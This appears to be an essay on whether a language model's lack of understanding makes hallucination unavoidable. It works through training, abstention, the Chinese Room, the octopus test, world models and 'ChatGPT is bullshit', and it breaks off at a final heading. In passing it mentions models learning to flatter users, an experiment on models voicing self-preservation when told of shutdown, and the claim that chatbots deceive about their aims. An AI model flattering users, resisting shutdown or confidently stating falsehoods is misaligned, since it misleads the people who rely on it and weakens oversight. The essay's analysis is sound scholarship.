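# Does a lack of understanding make language-model hallucination inevitable?

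## What the question is, and what "inevitable" can mean

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. Such models power chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. They sometimes state a plausible falsehood as fact, which researchers call a hallucination (some prefer "confabulation"). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report asking these three chatbots on 11 November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named a "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" on the New York Stock Exchange, although the initials do not match. DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. PGGB is the PanGenome Graph Builder, software for comparing many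 genomes at once, which Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Building pangenome graphs*. None of the chatbots said that it did not know, and none searched the web.

People disagree about whether engineers can eliminate hallucination. Some philosophers and linguists trace it to what they say language models are by nature, systems that do not understand what they say or do not care whether it is true. On that view, some errors will remain whatever engineers do. Others hold that reliability depends on how developers train, score and equip a model, and that it can keep improving whether or not the model understands anything.

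### How a chatbot comes to give an answer

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, a model processes a huge body of text and learns to predict each word from the words before it. The probability it gives to a whole sentence is the probability of the first word, times that of the second given the first, and so on. At each word, the model is penalised by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if it gave that word a one in two chance, and about 4.6 if it gave it a one in a hundred chance. Training adjusts the model to reduce these penalties over billions of examples, which brings its predictions closer to the patterns in the text.

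That calculation does not include whether a statement is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. True statements still have an indirect advantage. For example, most text that names the capital of France names Paris. The letters PGGB appear far less often. Sentences that begin "PGGB stands for" nearly always continue with a capitalised phrase, and an invented phrase fits that pattern about as well as the real one.

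Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. People or automatic graders rate its answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. The effect depends on what the graders reward, which can include answering "I don't know". But if raters like agreeable answers, the model learns to flatter its users. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes this side effect as especially dangerous for scientists who want criticism of their own interpretations.

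Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some usable signal of how likely it is to be right. Its confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, just as a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain. Calibration differs from knowledge. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is well calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Calibration is still useful for abstention, because if a model answers only when its calibrated confidence is at least 90%, no more than about one answer in ten will be wrong.

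Retrieval is a different remedy. The system fetches documents or search results, and the model answers from those, so it doesn't have to rely on what it memorised in training. If the system fetches the Garrison paper, the model can answer the PGGB question from the text. But the model can still misread a document, or the system can fetch the wrong one.

### The argument from missing understanding

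The case for inevitability runs as follows.

1. Language models lack understanding of what they say, or concern for whether it is true.
2. Whatever lacks these must hallucinate at some rate that no improvement can remove.
3. So language models must hallucinate at some rate that no improvement can remove.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. Some versions of premise 1 concern understanding, a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean competence, which is what a system can reliably do with language and the world. It can also mean something beyond behaviour, such as a grasp of meaning or conscious thought, which could differ between two systems that behave identically. Other versions concern truth. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* describes ChatGPT as producing bullshit, the philosopher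 Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard to whether it is true.

Premise 1 may be impossible to settle by testing. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) allows that true understanding, if machines ever have it, may be indistinguishable from simulated understanding. Premise 2 is about error rates, which are easier to study, so most of the evidence in the following cases bears on premise 2, and premise 1 can stay open. If premise 2 is false, the argument fails even if language models understand nothing. Hallucination might still be inevitable for another reason, such as a statistical limit on what anyone can learn from finite data, but a lack of understanding would not be the explanation.

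Premise 2 is false if read literally. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, yet such a model understands nothing. The premise's defenders obviously have a more useful claim in mind, so before testing it we should limit it to systems that answer a good share of the wide range of questions people ask them.

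Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, defend premise 2 at length. They contrast the transformer, the network design behind most language models, with human understanding as the German philosopher Martin Heidegger described it. People meet things within a world that has a past and a future, in some mood, with something at stake for them. These structures rule out certain thoughts in advance. They argue that a transformer lacks these structures because it computes the significance of each word only from its relations to the other words in the text. It also has to continue every text it receives, so when a prompt calls for one of the missing structures, they say, the model produces something fluent and false.

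Ackermann and Emanuilov's main example is a request to explain how Aristotle's lessons from Galileo influenced his philosophy. Aristotle died about nineteen centuries before Galileo was born, but both names appear close to astronomy and philosophy in the training text, so a model may give an explanation anyway. Ackermann and Emanuilov grant that current leading models are less likely to make this mistake, and that a model which makes it will often give both men's dates correctly when asked directly. They attribute the progress to "scaffolding", meaning retrieval, outside tools and extra training around the transformer, which they think can "mask but never resolve" the problem.

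The step about having to continue every text is weak because "I don't know" is also a continuation, and post-training can make it more probable. Ackermann and Emanuilov attribute part of the pressure to answer to training that rewards complete answers and penalises refusals, and developers can change what they reward. The evidence is also thin. It includes seven outputs from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. One contains a plain hallucination, the claim that Marie Curie discovered nuclear fission in 1950. Others are clumsy fiction rather than false statements of fact, such as a story in which a man finishes his coffee, picks up a vacuum cleaner and goes to the opera. Another experiment counted expressions of self-preservation in twelve models' replies to messages about shutdown. None of this measures how often models state falsehoods or whether that rate has a lower limit.

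Any claim that hallucination is inevitable has to specify which improvements it covers. If retrieval supplies the right date, the user gets a correct answer, even if retrieval only masks the model's limit. A bare transformer might make some errors that no amount of further pretraining could remove, while the same transformer with a search engine and a fact-checker might not have that limit.

### Three readings of "inevitable"

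It also has to specify what is inevitable. Writers on hallucination use the word for at least three claims of very different strength.

- **The weak reading:** for every model there is some possible question that it answers wrongly.
- **The floor reading:** over the questions people really ask, the hallucination rate has a floor, a level above zero that no improvement of a given kind could get below.
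- **The practical reading:** the rate will stay too high for serious use.

All three readings have adherents, and some authors switch between them without saying so. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a theorem that computable models make errors on infinitely many inputs, which is a form of the weak reading, and then treats the result as applying directly to practical applications. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts a floor, stating that fundamental limits and imperfect data "guarantee some baseline hallucination rate".

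A news story carried by Fortune (2023) includes two of the readings. Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, which makes Claude, expected that a model would predict inaccurately at "some rate", but she did not say that the rate would be too high to tolerate. The linguist Emily Bender drew a practical conclusion from the mismatch between the technology and the uses its makers propose for it: "This isn't fixable." In a later interview, getAbstract's *If It Sounds Like Sci-Fi, It Probably Is*, she accepted that human feedback could train out certain kinds of error but still called the problem a fundamental design flaw.

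The weak reading does not entail the floor reading. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, illustrate this with a simple number series, which can be adapted to questions. Suppose there are infinitely many possible questions, and people ask question 1 half of the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question from number 21 onwards wrong is wrong about infinitely many questions, but people encounter one of its errors only about once in a million questions asked. If engineers improve the model so that its errors begin at number 31, it is still wrong about infinitely many questions, but people encounter an error only about once in a billion questions asked. Engineers can keep improving the model in this way forever, so although every version gets some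 questions wrong, there is no floor above zero on the error rate.

A system with an error floor can also still be fit for serious use, depending on how low the floor is and how much harm an error does. Suppose it were proved that no model could ever get below one wrong answer in 10,000. Someone who looks up twenty acronyms a day would meet a false one roughly every 500 days, which hardly matters. The same rate might be unacceptable for answers about the maximum load of a lift. Kalai and colleagues use these two examples to argue that the harm from an error depends on context. A floor of one in three would be much more serious, but most arguments for a floor do not include a figure.

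The practical reading can also look true at a given date even if there is no floor. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports on Humanity's First Exam, a test that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. The test repeatedly asks models easy questions in school arithmetic, reading comprehension and simple logic. The top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct attempt was enough. When every attempt had to be correct, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored just over 92% on the groups of easy questions. Part of that gap arises because small error rates add up over repeated attempts. A model that is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, gets ten out of ten only about 90% of the time. The stricter figure is the relevant one for someone who runs the same task all day, and it may well be too low for the job. But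 it describes the models of late 2026, and many of the errors it counts are in reasoning or reading, which need not be hallucinations. It is no reason to think that next year's models will do no better.

### The rival view and what would count against it

On the opposing view, reliability is an engineering property, like the failure rate of an aircraft part. Kalai and colleagues describe hallucination as an unintended outcome of training objectives and scoring "rather than an inherent LLM deficiency". OpenAI says more bluntly that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain. The company employs some of the researchers behind this analysis and has a commercial interest in its being right.

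OpenAI also holds that accuracy will never reach 100%, but a model can fall short of perfect accuracy without hallucinating. Suppose that ten questions in a hundred have no answer that anyone could find. The best possible model answers the other ninety correctly, so its accuracy is 90%. If it abstains on the remaining ten, its hallucination rate is zero.

Abstaining can make a model less useful, though. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a question about recent negotiations between two countries. In one bad answer, the model invents a trade agreement that cuts tariffs by 15%. In another, it says it is uncertain about every aspect of the talks, including those it has good information about. If developers could lower the hallucination rate only by making models withhold correct answers, the engineering view would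 be hard to defend, because the models would improve only by doing less. The fair test is whether errors still fall when usefulness stays roughly constant.

Missed deadlines are weaker evidence that hallucination is inevitable. In a Fortune story (2023), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that hallucination would be in a "much, much better place" within about two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it. In September 2025, OpenAI still called it a fundamental challenge for all large language models. The forecast was too optimistic, but slow progress does not show that there is a rate below which hallucination cannot fall. Developers now compete on hallucination rates. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reports benchmark results that rank Google's model as the least likely to hallucinate.

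A plateau would be more damaging to the engineering view, whose proponents would have to explain why error rates on ordinary questions had levelled off well above zero while training, scoring, retrieval and checking kept improving. They would face similar trouble if Ackermann and Emanuilov are right that errors return whenever a prompt goes beyond what the scaffolding covers, because each repair would then only move the failures elsewhere. Steadily falling rates across new kinds of question would be evidence against premise 2 but could not refute it, since a fall from 10% to 1% is compatible with a floor at 0.5%. A mathematical proof could establish a floor, which measurement cannot, if its assumptions hold for the whole system people use, including its search tools and its option of declining to answer.

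## The Chinese Room and the octopus: does missing understanding predict errors?

Two famous thought experiments describe a character who handles messages without knowing what they mean, the condition that premise 1 attributes to language models. They have conflicting implications for premise 2, the claim that this condition causes errors no improvement can remove. The philosopher John Searle's character answers as well as a native speaker, while the octopus imagined by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller fails once the conversation turns to something new.

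### A room that gives the right answers

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Readers can infer that he did not eat it. Schank's programs could answer such questions too, because they held a representation of what people know about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

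Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the three batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. The rules correspond to a computer program. He also receives stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would.

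Searle then supposes that he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Since he does everything a computer running the program would do, he concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

One objection, the "systems reply", is that the man is only one part of a system of man, rules and paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room, and he would still understand no Chinese. Philosophers disagree about whether this answer succeeds, but the dispute makes no difference to the error rate, because the room's answers are as accurate as a native speaker's either way. The man also replies that the story leaves something open whenever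 a native speaker would.

Searle's argument therefore supports premise 1 but describes a counterexample to premise 2. The counterexample is hypothetical, since Searle assumes that someone could write such rules and does not try to show it.

### The octopus and the bear

Bender and Koller published their thought experiment in 2020, in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They distinguish form, such as the letters in a text, from meaning, which they define as a relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate. They argue that a system that learns from form alone cannot learn meaning.

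In the octopus thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange text messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen anything the messages are about, but over time it learns to predict how B will reply to A. Eventually it grows lonely, cuts B off and answers in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the octopus has seen plenty of it. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus cannot build the device or picture it, so it can only send the kind of vague praise B has sent before. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to defend herself, and the octopus has no useful advice.

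Julian Michael's *To Dissect an Octopus* (2020) distinguishes the octopus argument from Searle's. Searle asks whether a machine that behaves perfectly understands, whereas Bender and Koller expect the octopus to make mistakes because its training lacked something. Michael also notes that they make only the modest prediction that the octopus will fail some test, and Koller agreed that unrestricted communication would "eventually" expose it. This is close to the weak reading of "inevitable", since an octopus that went wrong once in a million messages would still fail at some point, though perhaps not in A's lifetime. The failure also need not be a hallucination, because the octopus might only offer vague praise for a catapult.

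Bender and Koller also tried their questions on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 with pretraining only. When they gave it A's cry for help about the bear and the sticks, it continued, "You're not going to get away with this!" It also failed at simple sums, either giving a wrong number or not answering. They attributed the failures to GPT-2 not knowing what its sentences meant. They wrote that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text.

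Michael offers another explanation. GPT-2's task was to continue web text plausibly, and a cry about a bear could come from a story in which the next speaker is menacing. He cites a similar result for BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. For "A robin is not a ___", its top two suggestions were "robin" and "bird". Predicting which words appear in a sentence is a different task from predicting which words would make it true. A model trained only for the first task may have abilities that it hasn't been trained to use for the second.

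The prediction about arithmetic failed within weeks. In the summer of 2020 the blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of the same prompts on GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger successor to GPT-2. According to Michael, it got the sums right and, after some prompt refinement, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. Michael thought the need for refinement partly supported Bender and Koller, since someone fleeing a bear has no time to refine a prompt. He added that recalling official advice on bears is not the same as improvising with sticks. But GPT-3 was a pure language model, so its success at arithmetic is harder to dismiss.

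Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* that the prediction failed because Bender and Koller underestimated what a learner can infer by preferring simple theories. He compares the octopus to early astronomers, who could watch lights in the sky but not touch or move them. Many theories fitted what they saw, and a preference for simpler ones helped them choose. An octopus might likewise work out something about tides, and later about physics, by looking for the simplest account of the messages. Guerzhoy shows only that nobody has given a clear reason why it could not succeed, not that it would.

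Later models do much better on easy questions, with near-perfect single-attempt scores on Humanity's First Exam. These models also learn from human ratings, and many learn from images, so they are no longer in the octopus's position. Bender and Koller could fairly reply that their thesis was never about such systems, but then it does not imply a minimum error rate for the chatbots people now use.

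### Two senses of understanding

Together, the two thought experiments create a dilemma for premise 2.

If two systems give the same answers to the same questions, they make the same number of errors, whatever else differs between them. Searle treats understanding as something beyond behaviour, which the native speaker has and the man in the room lacks, even though their error rates are equal. So even if we knew that a language model lacked understanding in this sense, we could not work out from that alone how often it would be wrong.

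Suppose instead that understanding is competence. Then a lack of understanding predicts errors almost by definition, because someone who cannot reliably answer questions about bears will get some wrong if he answers them all. But competence comes in degrees, and it can grow. GPT-3 could do simple sums that GPT-2 could not. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) describes a smaller change, in which the 2022 version of GPT-3 gave fewer absurd answers than the 2020 version and tended to make subtler errors. A model's competence has to be measured subject by subject. To show that today's incompetence makes errors permanent, a defender of premise 2 needs a separate reason why competence must stop growing. Even a permanent gap in competence need not cause hallucinations, because a model can abstain on the questions it cannot answer.

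The argument from missing understanding looks strongest when someone relies on Searle for premise 1 and on the octopus for premise 2. The word "understanding" then changes its meaning between the premises, and the conclusion does not follow. (Indifference to truth raises the same difficulty, since it could be a hidden attitude or a measurable habit of speech.)

Researchers also disagree about premise 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing specialists agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. It also reports computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that the question is ultimately empirical, and that researchers should examine whether a model's internal representations have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide. This suggests a better defence of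 premise 2, because internal structure can affect how a system handles new questions.

### Is understanding the only practical route to reliability?

A defender of premise 2 can grant that Searle's room is conceivable but deny that anyone could build it. The difficulty is in writing the rules. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10<sup>80</sup> possible strings of twenty words. Even if only one string in 10<sup>40</sup> were a sensible question, there would be 10<sup>40</sup> questions, far too many for anyone to answer individually in advance. The rules would have to be general enough to give correct answers to questions their writers never foresaw.

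Perhaps only rules that capture how the world works could do this. Schank's programs could answer the hamburger question because they contained information about restaurants. To advise A on her catapult, a system would need information about ropes, weights and coconuts in a form it could apply to a new device. It may be impossible to build such a system without giving it understanding. If so, a system without understanding could in principle behave identically to one with it, but in practice it would fail on new cases.

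An experiment with driving directions gives this reply some support. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* describes a model that gave turn-by-turn directions in New York City with near-perfect accuracy. It would have seemed dependable to anyone who tested it only on ordinary journeys, but its performance fell sharply when researchers closed some streets and added detours. They reconstructed the map implied by its routes and found many nonexistent streets, some connecting distant intersections.

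So high accuracy on familiar cases can hide a weakness that matters on unfamiliar ones. But this model lacked an accurate map, and engineers know how to give a computer a map. Premise 2 requires that reliability depend on something the model lacks and can neither acquire through training nor be given from outside. The New York experiment did not test whether the model could acquire or be given what it lacked.

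### Marcus and the missing world model

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argued in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models* (June 2025) that they lack proper world models. He defines these as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of some set of things in some part of the world. For example, a video game has one that tracks where each character is and what it is carrying. A database of people and their addresses also has one.

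Marcus writes that nobody can point to the place in a language model that holds all its information about a given person, or to the procedure that updates that information. He says models reconstruct their answers from scraps of text, and "that is why they hallucinate, frequently". His example is the comedian Harry Shearer, whom ChatGPT described as British. Shearer was born in Los Angeles, as the first page of his Wikipedia entry states. A database with one entry for his birthplace would always return the same answer, whereas ChatGPT's answer can change with small details of the conversation.

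Marcus's main evidence comes from chess. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen cannot jump over a knight, but then tried to do so in a game. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher got o3, a newer OpenAI model, to make illegal moves after only four moves in one game and six in another. Marcus argues that openings are easy to imitate because the training text contains so many of them, but that most middle-game positions have never occurred before, so a player has to know where the pieces are.

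This version of the argument is about competence, so evidence can count for or against it. It explains the chess errors well. It also implies that hallucination is avoidable, because Marcus says that language models would not need to hallucinate if they had reliable access to the relevant databases. He considers web search a partial workaround. On his account, then, hallucination results from a design choice, and he has long urged developers to make a different one. The economist Brad DeLong (2026) writes more bluntly in *Please* that "without a world model, correlation matrices will always hallucinate". His claim, too, is conditional, since it applies only to systems that lack a world model, and engineers are trying to build systems that have one. Quanta Magazine reported in September 2025 that every large AI laboratory wanted to develop world models. Google DeepMind and OpenAI were betting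 that these would emerge from training on enough video, simulations and other data, while Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought they would need a new design.

More recently, Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, granted that "there is an argument that things are improving", but objected that models might not improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars that investors are putting in. This practical objection does not imply that there is a floor on error rates.

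Some researchers dispute the claim that language models have no world models. Marcus himself mentions one solid-looking exception from 2023, in which researchers trained a model on lists of Othello moves and could then read the state of the board from the model's internal activity. He knew of no such result for a more complicated game, but Adam Karvonen had reported one in 2024 for a small model that learned chess from written lists of moves. Both models were trained only on form, yet they built a representation of something the text was about. Both games have fixed rules and small boards, so the results don't guarantee a dependable model of medicine or law, but they are evidence against the idea that predicting text can never produce a world model.

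The psychologist Elan Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, agrees with Marcus that a language model stores no model of the world, but argues that the human brain works in a similar way, feeding each experience and action back in to produce the next. If he is right, people manage without the world model that Marcus thinks reliability requires. But his view of the brain is contentious, and the Othello result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models store no model of the world.

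Other critics of the octopus argument hold that a model's words have meaning. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that nobody learns what "justice", "prime number" or "quark" means by perceiving one, and that a model can learn the relations between such concepts from text. It also summarises a different reply from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. People who have never seen the Andromeda galaxy can still refer to it, because they belong to a community that has long used the name. A model that learns from that community's writing may be able to refer to the galaxy in the same way.

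If either reply succeeds, it undermines premise 1, at least for understanding in the sense of meaning something by one's words. But neither reply gives any reason to expect fewer hallucinations. A model that refers to the Andromeda galaxy may still get its distance from Earth wrong, and it couldn't say anything false about the galaxy without referring to it.

### People who understand and still confabulate

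Premise 2 is appealing partly because of an unspoken comparison with people, who understand what they say. But psychologists have found that people sometimes confabulate, which means they produce fluent false accounts without meaning to deceive anyone.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive face in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead.

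Participants noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. Including swaps that participants later said they had suspected, the figure was no more than 26%. In the remaining trials, people explained a choice they had not made, and some mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the wrong face had. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

These participants knew what earrings were and understood the question, so understanding does not guarantee accurate reports. A confident falsehood is therefore weak evidence that the speaker lacks understanding. The experiment does not refute premise 2, which is about systems without understanding. Its conditions were also unusual, because the experimenters deceived the participants and then asked about their motives, which people cannot look up.

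Most people who had never heard of PGGB would say so if asked what it stood for. To give that answer, they have to understand the question, notice that they don't know, and be willing to admit it. The participants in the face experiment understood the question but mostly failed to notice that anything was wrong. A language model might be able to detect when it lacks an answer, whether or not it understands anything.

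## The paper "ChatGPT is bullshit" and its critics

In "ChatGPT is bullshit", the University of Glasgow philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argue that language models permanently lack concern for truth, like a person who notices that she doesn't know an answer and makes one up anyway. The paper was published in *Ethics and Information Technology* in June 2024, and by early July people had read it more than 400,000 times, according to Times Higher Education's *Blind faith in tech bros driving cheating, say ChatGPT critics* (2024). The paper defends the version of premise 1 that concerns truth. If the philosophers are right, the remaining question is whether this lack of concern causes errors that no improvement can remove.

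### The liar and the bullshitter

Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" appeared in 1986, and again as a short book in 2005. It starts by contrasting bullshit with lying. Robison-Greene (2025) explains in *Frankfurtian Bullshit 2.0* that liars and honest speakers are in a sense playing the same game, because both recognise the truth as a target, which the honest speaker aims at and the liar aims away from. For example, a man who wants to send the police in the wrong direction needs a view about which way the thief went. The liar also has to hide that he is trying, in Frankfurt's words, "to lead us away from a correct apprehension of reality" (quoted in *Epistemically exploitative bullshit*).

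A bullshitter needs no view about the facts. For example, a student who has not done the reading may talk confidently in a seminar to seem prepared. Some of his remarks may be true, but he isn't trying to make them true or false. He hides what Frankfurt calls "his enterprise" (quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*) from the others, who think he is trying to describe the book accurately. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a visiting politician who says that the people make this town the wonderful place it is. He doesn't know or care whether that is true (the town may simply be rich in natural resources), and he doesn't mind whether his listeners believe it, as long as they think he is sincere.

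Frankfurt considered indifference to truth extremely dangerous because institutions depend on people respecting the difference between true and false. This worry about bullshit's effect on society implies nothing about how often a given bullshitter is wrong, and a well-informed one might be right most of the time.

### Hard and soft bullshit

Frankfurt's remarks do not all fit one definition of bullshit. In some places he requires only a lack of concern with truth. In others he says that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about what he is up to. Some of his own examples meet only the weaker condition. In one, Fania Pascal, who was ill, told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. She had no idea how such a dog feels, but she was hardly trying to deceive him about that.

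Hicks, Humphries and Slater deal with this by treating bullshit as a genus with more than one species:

- **Bullshit** is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
- **Hard bullshit** is bullshit produced with the intention of misleading the audience about the speaker's agenda.
- **Soft bullshit** is bullshit produced without that intention.

By "utterance" the Glasgow philosophers presumably mean an assertion, as Wyatt points out in *Output first*. Someone who asks a question isn't concerned with whether it is true either, but that doesn't make the question bullshit. On these definitions the bluffing student produces hard bullshit and Pascal produces soft bullshit. The philosophers are confident that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, and they argue more tentatively that it also produces hard bullshit.

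### The argument that ChatGPT bullshits

"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT produces soft bullshit because it is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, then trivially it does not intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they must reflect its design, and its designers built it to produce text that nobody can tell from human writing, so it would aim to be convincing rather than accurate.

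The argument that ChatGPT bullshits even if it has no intentions would also apply to things that nobody would call bullshitters. A rock has no intentions, and the authors accept that calling it a bullshitter would be absurd. They answer that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like a series of assertions. But a speaking clock, the telephone service that announces the time, also produces sentences without having intentions, and nobody would accuse it of bullshitting. The authors could reasonably reply that engineers built the clock to be accurate and built ChatGPT to sound human. But then the argument without intentions, like the argument with them, depends on what ChatGPT's designers were trying to achieve.

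The authors base this argument mostly on pretraining. In their Scientific American article, they doubt that a model understands what it says because, they write, nothing in the process checks whether the text is true. They mention post-training, but describe it as people "judging whether the outputs constitute sensible speech". Their claim that nothing checks for truth fits pretraining well. But in post-training, graders can also mark answers right or wrong, and a developer who rewards the right ones has added a check on truth.

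Hard bullshit requires something like an intention to mislead, and "ChatGPT is bullshit" offers two ways to attribute one to ChatGPT. The first compares ChatGPT's development to artificial selection, in which breeders keep the animals that suit their purpose. Selection gives a thing a function, and many philosophers hold that a function is directed at a goal in much the way an intention is. If ChatGPT's function is to imitate a human speaker, then it presents itself as having beliefs and aims that it may not have, which amounts to deception about its agenda.

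The other way uses what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires and seeing whether this predicts its behaviour. We expect a chess program to protect its queen because it "wants" to win, and we are usually right, whatever is going on inside the machine. "ChatGPT is bullshit" claims that we will predict ChatGPT badly if we suppose that it wants to tell the truth, and better if we suppose that it wants to pass for a normal conversational partner. However, ChatGPT normally tells people who ask that it is an AI, which is awkward for this argument.

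If neither way works, "ChatGPT is bullshit" falls back on the claim that the user may be the bullshitter. Many students who hand in a ChatGPT essay may not care whether it is accurate and may want the marker to believe that an attentive person wrote it. But someone who got the same text from ChatGPT and checked every line would not be bullshitting, so this version of the charge does not concern the model's nature.

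"ChatGPT is bullshit" also objects to the word "hallucination". Macbeth hallucinates a dagger, but his eyesight is normally reliable, so the word suggests that a working faculty has briefly failed. According to the paper, nothing unusual happens when a chatbot produces a falsehood, because the same next-word prediction produces its true statements. The paper rejects "confabulation" for a similar reason, since that word suggests that the program invents things only when it has a gap to fill. It concludes that the errors show ChatGPT is bullshitting "even when it's right".

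### What indifference implies for error rates

If everything a language model produces is bullshit, that is as true of a model that is wrong 0.1% of the time as of one that is wrong 40% of the time. A feature that all of a model's answers share cannot explain why some of them are false, or how many are false.

"ChatGPT is bullshit" concedes most of what an opponent needs here. It accepts that true sentences tend to be likelier continuations than false ones, so a program that predicts text can do better than chance. It adds that human bullshitters can too, and that some truth helps make good bullshit convincing. It sets no limit on how accurate a speaker who is indifferent to truth can be.

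Indifference to the truth doesn't determine how often a speaker is wrong, either. Imagine a bored railway clerk who reads departure times from a timetable and doesn't care whether they are right. Nearly all of his answers are correct, and if the railway fixes a misprint in the timetable, he will become more accurate without caring any more than before. A passenger who sincerely wants to help but misremembers the times will send people to the wrong train.

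Concern for truth usually makes people more reliable because those who care look things up, check their work and admit when they don't know. Engineers can try to get a system to do the same things, whether or not anything in it cares. "ChatGPT is bullshit" says that ChatGPT "does not and cannot care" about the truth of its output. Even if no engineering could change that, its error rate could still fall.

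### A forecast that someone can check

"ChatGPT is bullshit" also argues that the word "bullshit" helps people predict what a chatbot will do, a claim that does have consequences for error rates. On this view, someone who believes the chatbot hallucinates will suppose that it has misperceived something, and will try to correct its beliefs and fix its inputs, a strategy the paper describes as having had "limited if any success". Someone who believes it bullshits will be better at identifying the situations in which it will state falsehoods.

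"ChatGPT is bullshit" could predict that a program that aims only to convince will go wrong mostly where a falsehood sounds as good as the truth. The chatbots' answers about PGGB seem to fit this prediction, since few readers know what the letters stand for, but the rarity of PGGB in the training text explains them equally well without assuming indifference to the truth. Rarity explains Claude's answer better, because that answer didn't match the initials, and a program trying to convince readers would have matched them. A single answer is weak evidence, but a large collection of errors might show which explanation predicts them better.

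The remark about inputs is easier to test. Giving models accurate documents should greatly reduce errors if they state falsehoods largely because they lack information, but should help little if they do so because they aim at something other than truth. The authors thought that early attempts to connect chatbots to databases bore out the second prediction. An experimenter can ask the same model the same questions with and without documents and compare the errors, while making sure that the model answers a similar share of the questions each time.

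However, the forecast in "ChatGPT is bullshit" is cautious. The paper mentions OpenAI's plan to train models to reason step by step, and says there is reason to doubt that this will "completely solve the problem". The same could be said of nearly any repair to any technology. The paper adds that the result might be a broader form of AI rather than a large language model. If so, the paper's thesis, like Bender and Koller's about pure language models, would no longer apply to the systems people use.

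The appeal to Dennett in "ChatGPT is bullshit" also doesn't settle whether hallucination is inevitable. Dennett's intentional stance allows us to attribute to a system whatever desires best predict its behaviour. If we could best predict some future chatbot's behaviour by assuming that it wants to answer correctly but sometimes lacks the information, then by the paper's own method we should say that it wants to tell the truth.

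### Judging the answer instead of the speaker

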